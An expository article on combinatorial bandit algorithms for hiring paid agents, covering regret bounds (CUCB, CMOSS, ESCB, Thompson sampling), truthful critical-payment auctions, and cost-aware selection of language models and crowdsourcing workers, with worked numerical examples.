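# Combinatorial bandits for learning the quality of paid agents, and why truthful exploration is expensive

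## The problem of learning who is good while paying them

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a decision maker picks one of several options, and learns how good an option is only by picking it. In a combinatorial bandit, the decision maker picks a group of options at once. The original application was the design of medical trials, and web companies now use the same models to place advertisements and rank search results. When the options are firms or people who charge for their work, the buyer has to learn both how good each one is and how little each one would accept, and learning one interferes with learning the other.

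Suppose a company needs photographs labelled and can choose from 100 labelling firms. In each round it hires ten of them, gives each one photograph, and checks the ten labels. A correct label is worth one dollar to the company and a wrong one is worth nothing. Each firm has a fixed success rate, perhaps 0.9 or 0.6, which the company does not know at the start. Each firm also has a cost per photograph, between zero and one dollar, which only the firm knows. The company plans to do this for 10,000 rounds.

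In the literature, the firms are called agents, or arms, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that gave the model its name. The ten firms hired together are called a set, or super arm. An agent's quality is the mean of the outcomes it delivers, here its success rate, and the horizon, T, is the number of rounds. After each round the company sees a separate result for every firm it hired and nothing about the other ninety, which is called semi-bandit feedback. When jobs come in visibly different types, such as day and night photographs, the type is called the context, and a firm can have a different quality in each.

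### Why hiring the current favourite can fail for ever

To set costs aside for now, we can assume that every firm charges the same fixed price, so the company wants only the ten best. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the tension in all such problems as one between exploration, which means trying options to get information, and exploitation, which means using whatever looks best on present evidence. Here, exploring means giving an untested firm a job that a proven firm could have done.

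The usual measure of success is regret, the total value lost against a buyer who knew every quality from the start. For a company that hires one firm per round it is

R(T) = T · q(best) − (q(hired in round 1) + … + q(hired in round T)),

where q is quality. For sets of ten, the total quality of the ten best firms takes the place of q(best). If regret grows in proportion to T, the company never stops making the same mistake. If it grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

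A greedy policy, which tries every firm a few times and then always hires the one with the best record, can get stuck with a worse firm. Suppose a company hires one of two firms each round, where firm A succeeds 60% of the time and firm B 90%. The company tries each once. With probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, A succeeds and B fails, so A's average is 1 and B's is 0. A's average will later drift down towards 0.6, but it can never reach 0 because it includes a success, so the company never hires B again. It then loses an average of 0.3 correct labels per round, or about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

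The expected loss from this accident is 180 labels over 10,000 rounds and 1,800 over 100,000, so regret is proportional to T. A longer trial makes the accident less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves a similar failure for problems in which the arms' rewards are related, and the proof shows why the greedy rule doesn't correct its mistake. The favourite's record is accurate, but the few early results from the other agents are misleading, and the rule never adds to them.

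A large pool of agents makes this less of a problem. Some good firms will have bad luck at the start, but others will not, and the company may not much care which good firms it ends up with. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) analyses a sequential version of the greedy rule, with regret averaged over the distribution from which the qualities are drawn. In the most favourable case it treats, regret grows only like √T once the number of arms exceeds √T. For 10,000 rounds that threshold is 100, the size of the company's pool. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't justify skipping exploration, because it covers one hire per round and this company needs ten good firms at once.

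The simplest remedy is to explore first, hiring every firm N times regardless of the results and then using only the firm with the best record. With two firms, each firm's average is off by about √(log T / N) after N jobs, so the chosen firm may be worse than the other by about that much in every remaining round. Over T rounds, the total loss, or regret, is then roughly N from the trial plus T · √(log T / N) from the later rounds. A longer trial raises the first term and lowers the second. Ignoring logarithms, the two terms balance when N is around T^(2/3), which makes the regret around T^(2/3) as well.

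The company can do better by using the results so far to decide which firm to hire next. The UCB1 algorithm gives every firm an upper confidence bound, which is its average so far plus a bonus of √(2 log T / m), where m is the number of times the company has hired it, and then hires the firm with the highest bound. With T at 10,000, the bonus is 0.43 after 100 jobs and 0.14 after 1,000. A firm that failed its first job still has a large bonus, so it soon gets a second chance, unlike a firm with a long, mediocre record. If a firm is worse than the best by a gap d, the algorithm has enough evidence to rule it out after about log T / d² jobs. Each of those jobs adds d to the regret, so the firm adds about log T / d in total. In the worst case over all possible qualities, regret grows like √T, and Slivkins notes that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

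The difference between T^(2/3) and √T matters a lot because their ratio grows with the number of rounds, T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, they equal 10,000 and 1,000. The combinatorial version of UCB applies the same kind of bonus to each member of a set.

### Paying firms that know their own costs

With costs included again, the company wants the ten firms with the most quality left over after cost, and it has to ask the firms what their costs are. Suppose each firm names a price per photograph once, at the start, and the company then hires as it sees fit. This is a reverse auction, in which sellers bid the price at which they will work and the buyer chooses among them.

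Despite its name, incentivized exploration is a different problem from the one here, where the buyer chooses the arms and the agents act only through the prices they ask. In incentivized exploration, self-interested users choose the arms themselves, prefer whatever already looks best, and need persuading to try the rest. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes this problem for single options, and *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) describes it for sets.

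If the company pays each firm what it asks, a firm with a cost of 50 cents has no reason to ask for 50 cents, since it would earn nothing. It will ask for as much as it thinks it can get. The firms' asking prices then depend on their guesses about the competition, so the company may pass over the firm that would have served it best.

William Vickrey's 1961 second-price auction removes the guessing. When sellers offer identical goods, the buyer picks the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid. A seller's bid determines whether the seller wins but not how much the seller is paid, so inflating it can only lose the seller the job.

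Labelling firms are not identical, so the company has to weigh quality against price. Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, use the natural score, quality minus bid, for a buyer who hires one agent per round, or none if every score is negative. Suppose the company knows the qualities of three firms, and all three bid their true costs:

| Firm | Quality | Cost and bid | Score | Highest winning price |
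|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Firm A wins, although C is half the price. The company does not pay A its bid. It pays the critical payment, the highest price A could have asked and still won:

critical payment = own quality − best competing score,

where zero counts as a competing score, because the company can always hire nobody. For A this is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.

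Neither A nor B can gain from a false bid. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011) gives the argument for buyers, and it works the same way for sellers with the signs reversed. A firm that wins with a truthful bid would receive the same critical payment with any other winning bid, and nothing with a losing one. A gets 55 cents whether it asks for 40, 50 or 54, and gets no job if it asks for 60. A firm that loses with a truthful bid has a cost above its critical payment, so it can win only at a loss. B would have to ask for less than 40 cents to win, and would then receive 40 cents for work that costs it 50.

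The company has to pay A extra to get it to report its cost truthfully. A makes 5 cents more than its cost, and the company keeps 35 cents of value, exactly the surplus that C would have created. If the company had known A's cost, it could have paid 50 cents. The extra 5 cents is what A's private knowledge of its cost is worth when C is the next best choice.

The method is nearly the same when the company hires ten firms at a time, provided their values add up. The company picks the ten highest scores, excluding any that aren't above zero, and uses the eleventh-highest score to set every winner's payment. If the eleventh score is 0.30, a winning firm with quality 0.85 receives 55 cents and one with quality 0.70 receives 40 cents, whatever price either firm asked.

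### Why the allocation has to be monotone

The argument by cases assumed that each firm has one critical price, below which it wins and above which it loses. That holds when the allocation is monotone, meaning that a more competitive bid never gets an agent less work. Selecting by quality minus bid is monotone, since a lower bid can only raise a firm's score. *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations* (2017) states that, for a buyer who faces many sellers, a mechanism is truthful and safe to join if and only if selection is monotone in the declared cost and each winner receives its threshold price. This general result goes back to the economist Roger Myerson, and it implies that no payment rule can make a mechanism truthful if its selection is not monotone.

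Archer and Tardos prove this in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* for agents who can receive any amount of work, not just one job or none. Suppose a rule gives a firm 100 jobs if it bids 30 cents per job and 200 jobs if it bids 50 cents. If the firm's true cost is 50 cents per job, the extra 100 jobs cost it 50 dollars, so it must receive at least 50 dollars more for the higher bid or it will bid 30 cents instead. But if its true cost is 30 cents, the extra jobs cost it only 30 dollars, and it will bid 50 cents whenever the higher bid brings in more than 30 dollars extra. The difference in payment can't be both at least 50 dollars and at most 30 dollars, so no payments make the firm bid truthfully in both cases.

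When work does fall as the bid rises, the right payment is essentially unique. Let w(b) be the number of jobs a firm gets if it bids b, with all other bids fixed. In the version that gives nothing to a firm without work, the formula is

p(b) = b · w(b) + ∫ w(u) du,

where the integral runs from b up to 1, the highest possible cost. The first term covers the firm's declared costs. The second is its reward for not exaggerating them, and it adds up the work that the firm would still have got at every higher bid. For a single job, w is 1 up to the critical price and 0 beyond it, and for firm A the formula gives 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, as before.

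Over many rounds, the company needs more information to apply the formula, because it must know how many jobs a firm would have received at prices above its bid. Suppose a firm would get 6,000 jobs at any price up to 50 cents, 2,000 jobs at prices between 50 and 60 cents, and none above that. If it bids 40 cents, the company owes it $3,200 ($2,400 + $600 + $200). If its true cost is also 40 cents per job, it makes a profit of $800. Had it bid 55 cents, it would have received $1,200 for 2,000 jobs and made a profit of $400.

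### What counts as truthful

An agent's utility is the payment it receives minus the cost it bears. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, if an agent gets at least as much utility from bidding its true cost as from any other bid, whatever the others bid. It is individually rational if an agent that bids truthfully never has negative utility. *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (2024) states both conditions this way for sellers. The auction with known qualities meets both.

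Learning mechanisms are often truthful only in expectation, meaning that honesty is best for an agent on average over random draws that the mechanism itself makes. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, distinguish these draws from randomness in nature, such as whether a particular label turns out to be right. The designer controls the mechanism's draws but can only make assumptions about nature, which the agents may not share. Babaioff and his coauthors therefore prefer guarantees that average over the mechanism's draws alone and hold for every run of outcomes. Under such a guarantee, a firm may regret its bid after an unlucky draw, but no other bid would have given it a higher expected payoff beforehand.

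A mechanism is approximately truthful if no false bid gains an agent more than a stated small amount. Chen and colleagues measure this gain over the whole horizon, so a bound of 500 dollars over 10,000 rounds averages five cents a round. Whether that is enough to make a firm look for the most profitable false bid depends on the firm and on how hard the bid is to find.

### The auction needs what only hiring can reveal

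The arithmetic above assumed known qualities, but the company with 100 firms doesn't know them. It can use estimates instead, hiring the ten firms with the highest upper confidence bound minus bid and paying each the price at which it would just have lost that round. But the estimates come from past hires, which depended on the bids. A firm's bid affects whether it gets early jobs, and therefore which results the company sees and every later estimate, bonus and hire. For that reason, as Chen and colleagues point out, critical payments in each round do not guarantee truthfulness over all the rounds. The company also lacks the data to pay by the long-run formula. What it owes a firm that asked for 40 cents depends on how many jobs the firm would have got at 55. At 55 cents, some of those jobs would have gone to other firms, whose results would have changed the estimates, but nobody knows those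 results because the jobs never took place. In *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) trace the problem to these missing outcomes. Myerson's condition alone no longer suffices, because the company must also be able to compute the payments from what it has seen. They show that this requirement can force a buyer who wants truthful bids to learn more slowly.

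## How a combinatorial bandit learns from the sets it hires

If the company with 100 labelling firms ran an ordinary bandit algorithm that treated every possible group of ten as a separate option, it would have about 17.3 trillion options, too many to try even once each. The algorithm would also discard most of the information in each label. A correct label from firm 1 is evidence about all 1.7 trillion groups that contain firm 1, but an algorithm that keeps one score per group counts it only towards the group the company hired.

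A combinatorial bandit algorithm keeps one record per firm. With 100 firms and ten hires per round, ten rounds are enough to put a first result in each record. To judge a group, the company combines the records of the firms in it, even if those firms have never all worked in the same round. With four firms and two hires, this only reduces the number of records from six (one per pair) to four, but the number of possible groups grows far faster than the number of firms.

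Wei Chen, Yajun Wang and Yang Yuan proposed a general framework for combinatorial bandits in 2013. *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gives the full version. In this framework, any prices are known and fixed.

### Agents, sets and the oracle

The framework has n agents, also called base arms, whose outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Outcomes are independent from one round to the next but may be related within a round, as when several firms use the same software and make the same mistakes. The buyer also has a list of feasible sets, which might include every set of up to K agents or only those that meet a further rule, such as having no more than two firms from one country.

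A reward function gives the expected value of a set for any list of qualities. For the labelling company it is the sum of the members' qualities, but it can take other forms. Chen, Wang and colleagues use the example of an advertiser who picks web pages for an advertisement and wants as many people as possible to click on it at least once. If someone visits two of the chosen pages and would click with probability 0.6 on one and 0.5 on the other, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, not the sum of 1.1.

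Finally, an optimisation routine, called an oracle, takes a list of qualities and returns the best feasible set. For the labelling company, the oracle just sorts the firms by quality, or by quality minus price, and takes the top ten. Only the oracle depends on which sets are allowed and how their members combine, so the same learning algorithm works for advertising, labelling or network routing.

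The theory needs two conditions on the reward function. Monotonicity means that raising an agent's quality never lowers the value of any set. (It has nothing to do with the monotone allocation that truthful auctions need, which is about bids.) Bounded smoothness means that small errors in the qualities cause only small errors in the value of a set. In the version that Wang and Chen (2017), in *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, use, there is a constant B such that

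|value of S under q − value of S under q′| ≤ B · (sum over the members of S of |q_i − q′_i|),

where q and q′ are any two lists of qualities. B is 1 for a sum, and also for the chance of at least one click.

Some problems are too hard for an exact oracle. Choosing the advertiser's pages is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, even with all the click probabilities known. The framework therefore allows an oracle that finds a set worth at least a fraction α of the best one, with probability at least β. Regret then measures the shortfall from αβ times the best possible value:

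R(T) = T · α · β · (value of the best set) − (expected total value of the sets hired).

A buyer with no regret by this measure can still miss about 37% of the available value if it uses greedy selection, a common method for such problems, which guarantees an α of only about 0.63. The labelling company can sort its firms exactly, so its α and β are both 1.

### The algorithm with four firms and two hires

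The standard algorithm is CUCB, short for combinatorial upper confidence bound. In round t, the company takes these steps:

1. For each firm, it works out an upper confidence bound as in UCB1, but with a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2m) after m jobs. If the bound is above 1, it cuts it to 1.
2. It gives these bounds to the oracle as if they were the true qualities.
3. It hires the set that the oracle returns.
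4. It updates the average and the job count of every firm it hired.

A firm that hasn't done any jobs yet gets a bound of 1, so the company needs no separate trial phase. The bonus depends on the current round, not on the total number of rounds, so the company doesn't have to know in advance how long it will keep hiring.

Suppose the company has only four firms and hires two per round. In the first rounds the bounds are no help at all. In round 2, a firm that has done one job and failed it has an average of 0 and a bonus of 1.02, so its bound is still 1. If a firm gets 35% of its labels right and works every other round, more than twenty rounds go by before its bound drops below 1. By round 101 the four records have started to separate:

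| Firm | Correct / jobs | Average | Bonus | Bound, round 101 | Bound, round 102 | Bound, round 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 / 80 | 0.700 | 0.294 | 0.994 (hired) | 0.996 (hired) | 0.998 (hired) |
| B | 36 / 60 | 0.600 | 0.340 | 0.940 | 0.940 (hired) | 0.928 |
| C | 21 / 40 | 0.525 | 0.416 | 0.941 (hired) | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| D | 7 / 20 | 0.350 | 0.588 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.940 (hired) |

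In round 101 the company hires A and C. B has a better average than C, but C has done fewer jobs, and its larger bonus puts it just ahead. A gets its photograph right and C does not. C's average falls to 0.512 and its bonus shrinks slightly, so in round 102 the second job goes to B. B fails as well, and in round 103 the company hires D, which has the worst record of the four. D has done no jobs in the meantime, but its bound has risen from 0.938 to 0.940 because ln t grows. This slow rise prevents the company from rejecting a firm permanently after a few bad results.

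Trying D is probably wasteful in this example, because seven correct labels out of 20 are already fairly strong evidence that D is worse than B. CUCB's bonuses are wide because they have to hold for every firm at once in nearly every round. Several later algorithms improve on CUCB by narrowing them.

### Why high bounds lead to good sets

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its mean. The chance that an average of m results is off by more than the bonus, √(3 ln t / 2m), is at most 2/t³. The company doesn't know in advance how many jobs a firm will have done by round t, and allowing for every possible number raises this limit to 2/t². The chance that at least one of n firms' estimates is off by more than its bonus is therefore at most 2n/t², which is less than 0.1% for four firms in round 101.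 Summed over all rounds, 2n/t² is at most about 3.3n, so the rounds with such errors add at most a fixed amount to the company's expected loss, however long it continues.

In every other round, each firm's bound is at least its true quality and at most two bonuses above it. By monotonicity, the best set looks at least as good under the bounds as it really is. The oracle picked the hired set because it looks better still, or equally good. By smoothness, the hired set looks better than it really is by at most B times twice the sum of its members' bonuses. With B equal to 1, therefore,

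loss in one round ≤ 2 × (sum of the bonuses of the hired firms).

So the company can make an expensive mistake only when it hires firms it knows little about, and each such hire adds to what it knows.

Adding up these losses gives the regret bound. A firm that does M jobs in all contributes at most 2√(1.5 ln T) · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√M), which is less than 4√(1.5 ln T) · √M. The company makes KT hires over T rounds, and the sum of the square roots is largest when every firm gets an equal share, KT/n. The total is then at most about

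4.9 · √(nKT ln T),

plus a term that hardly depends on T. Branislav Kveton and three coauthors proved a bound of this order in 2015 for rewards that are sums, and Wang and Chen extended it to other smooth reward functions. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a looser bound, of order √(n³T log T) for sums, because they measured the error in a set by its worst-estimated member. For 100 firms and ten hires, the later bound is smaller by a factor of about 30.

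For the labelling company over 10,000 rounds, the bound is a loss of about 47,000 correct labels, nearly half of the 100,000 jobs. The bound is useful for showing how the loss grows with the number of rounds, not for forecasting the actual loss. Quadrupling the number of rounds slightly more than doubles the bound, so the bound per round falls by almost half.

When the best set is clearly better than the rest, a bound that depends on the gap is more informative. Let Δ be the difference in value between the best set and the next best. Wang and Chen's bound is then of order nK log T / Δ, which grows only logarithmically with T. This bound becomes very large when Δ is tiny, but choosing the next-best set then loses only Δ per round, or ΔT in total. The two limits are equal when Δ is about √(nK log T / T), where both give √(nKT log T) again.

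### How much room is left for improvement

Kveton and his coauthors also proved lower bounds, which Wang and Chen restate. No algorithm can guarantee a regret of lower order than √(nKT) over all such problems, or than (n − K)K log T / Δ when the gap is Δ. In the hard case, the 100 firms come in ten fixed teams of ten, and the members of a team all succeed or all fail together. The ten results from a team then give no more information than one. The company faces an ordinary bandit problem with ten options in which each result counts ten times as much, so its regret is of order 10 × √(10 × T), which equals √(100 × 10 × T).

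CUCB's worst-case regret is therefore within a factor of √(log T) of the best possible. Perrault, Boursier and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Efficiency of Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, note that when the buyer may choose any K of the n agents, as the labelling company may, CUCB's gap-dependent regret is of order n log T / Δ, without the factor K, and that this is optimal.

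In *Near-Optimal Regret for Efficient Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the remaining dependence on log T with an algorithm called CMOSS. It replaces CUCB's bonus with √(ln(KT / nm) / m), where m is the number of jobs a firm has done. This bonus drops to zero once the firm has done KT/n jobs, its equal share of all the work. In the labelling company's case, each firm's share is 1,000 jobs. At round 10,000, a firm with 100 jobs gets a bonus of 0.15 under CMOSS and 0.37 under CUCB, while a firm with 1,000 jobs gets none under CMOSS and 0.12 under CUCB. But the company has to know T beforehand to use CMOSS.

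The regret of CMOSS is of order (log K)² · √(nKT). This bound is eventually lower than CUCB's, which has a factor of √(log T) in place of (log K)², but that may take a very large number of rounds. With logarithms to base 2, as in the paper, (log K)² is 11 for ten hires, while √(log T) is below 4 for 10,000 rounds. The experiments are better evidence for CMOSS than the theorem. With 30 agents, ten hires and 100,000 rounds, CMOSS had less than half of CUCB's regret on synthetic data and about 40% less on data from the review site Yelp. It took 67 microseconds per round, against 57 for CUCB. An older algorithm, HYBRID, has a worst-case bound with no logarithmic factor when K is at most half of n, but it took 728 microseconds per round and had higher regret in these tests.

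Another way to explore less is to put a bonus on the whole set. CUCB adds up ten separate bonuses, which amounts to preparing for all ten estimates to be too low at once. If the firms' results are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel. Combes, Talebi and colleagues (2015), in *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited*, use this in their algorithm ESCB, which scores a set by the sum of its members' averages plus

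√( (f(t) / 2) · (sum over the members of 1/m_i) ),

where m_i is the number of jobs that member i has done and f(t) is ln t + 4K ln ln t. If ten firms have done 100 jobs each by round 10,000, this bonus is 2.2, while the ten CUCB bonuses add up to 3.7. Combes and colleagues prove a regret of order √K · n log T / Δ, better than CUCB's general bound by a factor of √K.

ESCB takes more computing time than CUCB. A set's ESCB score is not the sum of its members' scores, so the company can't find the best set by sorting. The basic algorithm compares every feasible set in every round, and Perrault and colleagues point out that the underlying problem is NP-hard in general. The labelling company has little reason to use ESCB, since CUCB already has the best possible rate when any set of ten firms is allowed. ESCB is more attractive when the feasible sets are restricted, for example to the routes through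 a network.

Thompson sampling avoids most of the computation by exploring at random. The combinatorial version that Perrault and colleagues analyse for independent outcomes keeps a probability distribution over each agent's quality. For a firm with s correct and f wrong labels, this is the Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. In each round, the company draws one quality per firm from these distributions and gives the draws to the oracle, so it needs only one oracle call, as in CUCB.

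Given the records in the table for round 101, C's draw would beat B's a little under a quarter of the time, and D's would beat B's about once in 40 rounds. CUCB's scores for the same three firms are within 0.003 of one another. So Thompson sampling gives weak firms fewer chances without ruling them out, and it often does better than UCB methods in practice.

Its guarantee is harder to rely on. For independent outcomes, Perrault and colleagues prove a regret bound of order (log K)² · n log T / Δ, which for large K is better than the bound Combes and colleagues proved for ESCB. But the full bound also includes a term that is constant in T and exponential in the size of the best set. With ten hires and a gap of 0.1, that term is on the order of 10^126. The bound is therefore useful only over horizons that no buyer will reach, and the evidence for using the method over a few thousand rounds is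 experimental.

All of these results assume that the company sees a result for every firm it hires. That assumption fails if the company consults firms one after another and stops at the first good answer, because it then rarely reaches the firms at the end of the queue. A similar problem caused an error in the 2013 paper's treatment of viral marketing, where a company chooses who gets free samples but not which of their friends hear about the product. Chen, Wang and colleagues corrected the error in the 2014 version. The correction added a factor of 1/p to the regret bound, where p is the smallest nonzero chance that an agent is used. Wang and Chen later removed that factor for problems in which rarely used agents also have less effect on the reward, including queues that stop at the first success. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor in general.

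### Choosing sets of language models

A buyer of language-model services faces much the same problem as the labelling company. Many providers offer to do the job at widely different prices, and published test scores may not reliably predict how well a model will do on the buyer's own tasks.

*Cost-Effective Online Multi-LLM Selection with Versatile Reward Models* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this. Its system, C2MAB-V, chooses up to four of nine models per question and covers three kinds of task. The reward for two models with qualities of 0.8 and 0.7 is 0.94 on tasks where one good answer from any model is enough, 1.5 on tasks where the models work on separate questions and their successes add up, and 0.56 on tasks where each model builds part of a project and one failure ruins it.

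The buyer also has a budget for its average spending per round. It can't know exactly what a question will cost, because answer lengths vary, so C2MAB-V estimates each model's average cost as well as its quality. It uses optimistic estimates of both, adding a bonus to the quality and subtracting one from the cost. Finding the best set within a budget is NP-hard, so C2MAB-V first solves an easier problem in which it may hire fractions of a model, then rounds the fractions to a real set. Its regret is of order √(nKT log T), divided by the smallest probability of seeing the results of a whole set, and its average overspending shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

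On a set of science questions, Dai and colleagues report that their method's ratio of reward to overspending was about four times that of CUCB and six times that of always using GPT-4. These figures overstate the method's advantage. CUCB ran without a budget, so it was bound to overspend, and a policy that hardly overspends gets a high ratio even if its answers are mediocre. The models are also several generations old, but the idea of learning cost and quality together has lasted.

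Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Cost-aware LLM-based Online Dataset Annotation*, study a harder case, in which the buyer has no correct answers to check against. Their method, CaMVo, labels each item by a weighted majority vote of several models. To choose the models, it converts the item into a list of 384 numbers that represent its content, uses these to predict how likely each model is to give the right label, and picks the cheapest set whose vote should be reliable enough. For instance, if three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 89.6% of the time.

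CaMVo uses lower confidence bounds where CUCB uses upper ones, so a model with a short record looks unreliable. The method then needs more models to reach the required confidence, and it starts with large, expensive sets that shrink as the estimates improve. Since CaMVo has no correct answers to check against, it counts a model as right when it agrees with the vote. When only one model votes, it always agrees with itself, so CaMVo learns nothing in those rounds. A more serious problem is that a model that shares the majority's mistakes is counted as right.

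The researchers tested it with seven models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The threshold in this table is the confidence required of a set, relative to a vote by all seven:

| Models used | Accuracy | Cost per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, weighted vote | 88.18% | $9.14 |
| CaMVo, threshold 0.98 | 88.59% | $8.57 |
| CaMVo, threshold 0.965 | 88.27% | $5.66 |
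| CaMVo, threshold 0.95 | 86.82% | $2.76 |
| CaMVo, threshold 0.90 | 84.88% | $1.19 |
| o3-mini alone | 85.92% | $1.10 |

At a threshold of 0.965, CaMVo matches the full vote for 38% less money. On 50,000 film reviews, it reached 95.45% accuracy for $2.83, against 95.61% for $6.29 when all the models voted. But a buyer who used only OpenAI's o3-mini would have had better accuracy than CaMVo at its 0.90 threshold, and paid less (last row of the table). The buyer couldn't have known beforehand that o3-mini was the best of the seven models, and would have had trouble finding out without correct answers. If it could get correct answers for even a few hundred items, though, it might do better to test the models on those first.

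The gain from voting also depends on the models making different mistakes. Elumar and colleagues assume the models' errors are independent, but acknowledge that this was a poor assumption for the film reviews, where GPT-4o alone slightly outperformed the vote of all seven models.

*Multinomial Subset Routing with Sum-Max Rewards and Operational Constraints* (Zhou and Huang, 2026) considers a buyer who must also spread work among experts, for example because each has limited capacity. There may be no single set that satisfies such limits, so the algorithm learns a probability for each expert and draws the set at random. If the set is formed from five draws, an expert with probability 0.1 is in it 41% of the time. A task has several parts, and the reward for each part comes from the best expert in the set. The buyer sees only the total reward, which is less information than semi-bandit feedback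 provides.

Their test used 2010 records of human crowd workers and no language models. The algorithm drew five times per round from a pool of 50 workers, for 10,000 rounds. Under the tightest limits, it stayed within them in all 20 runs and earned nearly as much reward as methods that ignored them. CUCB earned a high reward but has no mechanism for keeping to the limits and rarely did. It was also at a disadvantage because only the team's total reward was available, so Zhou and Huang had to credit every member of a set with the full amount. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how CUCB would perform with a separate result for each worker.

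None of these three systems has to find out what price a seller would accept. CaMVo uses a known price per token, and Zhou and Huang's algorithm uses known costs. C2MAB-V has to estimate how many tokens a model will use, but it multiplies that estimate by a posted rate. Their guarantees don't cover agents who set their own prices and can take the buyer's learning rule into account.

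## The view that a truthful auction in each round is enough

A buyer whose agents set their own prices could keep the combinatorial bandit almost unchanged. In each round, the buyer ranks the agents by comparing an optimistic estimate of each one's quality with its bid, hires the best K, and pays each of them its critical price. An agent gains nothing by bidding falsely in a single such auction. On this view, the agents will bid their true costs, and the buyer can learn roughly as fast as it would from passive agents.

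Gao, Huang and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called AUCB in their 2021 paper, *Auction-Based Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms with Strategic Arms*. One intended use was crowdsensing, in which a platform pays people to collect data, such as traffic or noise readings, with their phones.

### How AUCB hires and pays

Each agent names one price at the start, which stands for the whole run. The buyer has a total budget B instead of a fixed number of rounds. In round 1 it hires every agent and pays each one c_max, the highest cost that any agent could have. Nobody loses by taking part, and the buyer gets one result per agent. In every later round t, it takes these steps:

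1. It gives each agent an index, which is the agent's average so far plus a bonus of √((K + 1) ln t / m), where m is the number of times it has hired that agent.
2. It divides each index by the agent's bid and hires the K agents with the highest ratios.
3. It works out a payment for each hired agent from the bid and index of the agent in place K + 1, the best of those it turned away:

payment = own index × (bid of agent K + 1) / (index of agent K + 1), but never more than c_max.

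4. If the payments would use up the remaining budget, it stops. Otherwise it pays, observes the results and updates the records.

Suppose the buyer hires two agents, and the agent in third place has an index of 0.60 and bids 40 cents, or about 67 cents per unit of quality. At that rate, a hired agent with an index of 0.90 receives 60 cents and one with an index of 0.80 receives 53 cents. These are critical prices, so neither agent's payment depends on its own bid.

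AUCB divides by the bid rather than subtracting it as the labelling company did, because a buyer with a fixed budget wants the most quality per dollar. Ranking agents this way doesn't always give the best set. For example, if three agents have qualities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.14 and bid 40, 60 and 10 cents, the ranking selects the first two, which together deliver 1.9 units of quality per dollar. The first and third would deliver 2.28.

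AUCB's bonus is also much larger than CUCB's (3.7 times as large with 20 hires per round), so AUCB takes longer to stop hiring weak agents.

### What the regret bound is measured against

Gao and colleagues state a regret of order

NK³ · ln(B + NK² ln(NK²)),

where N is the number of agents. This grows only with the logarithm of the budget, as one would hope from a UCB method. They measure it against a buyer who knows every quality, hires the K agents with the best ratios, and pays each of them exactly its cost.

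The proof doesn't establish the bound against that benchmark. AUCB pays critical prices, which are usually above cost, so its budget runs out sooner. If the premium is 20% of costs, the informed buyer can afford 20% more rounds however large the budget B is, so the regret grows in proportion to B. The last step of the proof cancels the two buyers' numbers of rounds as if both paid the same prices. A logarithmic bound makes sense only against an informed buyer who also pays critical prices. *CMAB-based Reverse Auction for Unknown Worker Recruitment in Mobile Crowdsensing* (Xiao, An and colleagues, 2021) uses such a buyer as the benchmark for a very similar algorithm.

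The constants are large too. With 20 hires per round and a lowest possible cost of 0.1, the proof allows more than three million wrong selections for each agent, even when the best set beats the next best by a full unit of quality per dollar. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with 20 hires, the budget could not have paid for more than 500,000 rounds, so the evidence for AUCB's speed comes from the simulations rather than the proof.

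### What the simulations compared

The simulated agents had average qualities between 0.1 and 1 and costs drawn evenly from the same range. By default there were 60 agents, 20 hires per round and a budget of 500,000. Gao and colleagues compared AUCB with two kinds of method that explore first and then stop learning. One, which they call "separated", adapts an earlier truthful mechanism by Arpita Biswas and coauthors. It sets aside part of the budget, hires the agents in turn at the maximum price until that part is gone, and then runs auctions with frozen estimates. The other, called ε-first, spends a fixed share of the budget on random hiring. The table gives AUCB's average gain in total reward when one setting varies and the others stay at their defaults:

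| Setting varied | Gain over "separated" | Gain over ε-first with a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 19.49% | 21.65% |
| Agents, 50 to 100 | 17.67% | 18.98% |
| Hires per round, 10 to 50 | 12.49% | 15.51% |

The claim that AUCB earns "at least 12.49%" more refers to the lowest of these averages, so AUCB may not have led by that much in every setting.

Some of the gain comes from AUCB having no separate exploration phase after its first round. Under the formula that Gao and colleagues used, the separated method spends about a third of its budget on exploration when the budget is 10,000, and about 8% when it is 1,000,000.

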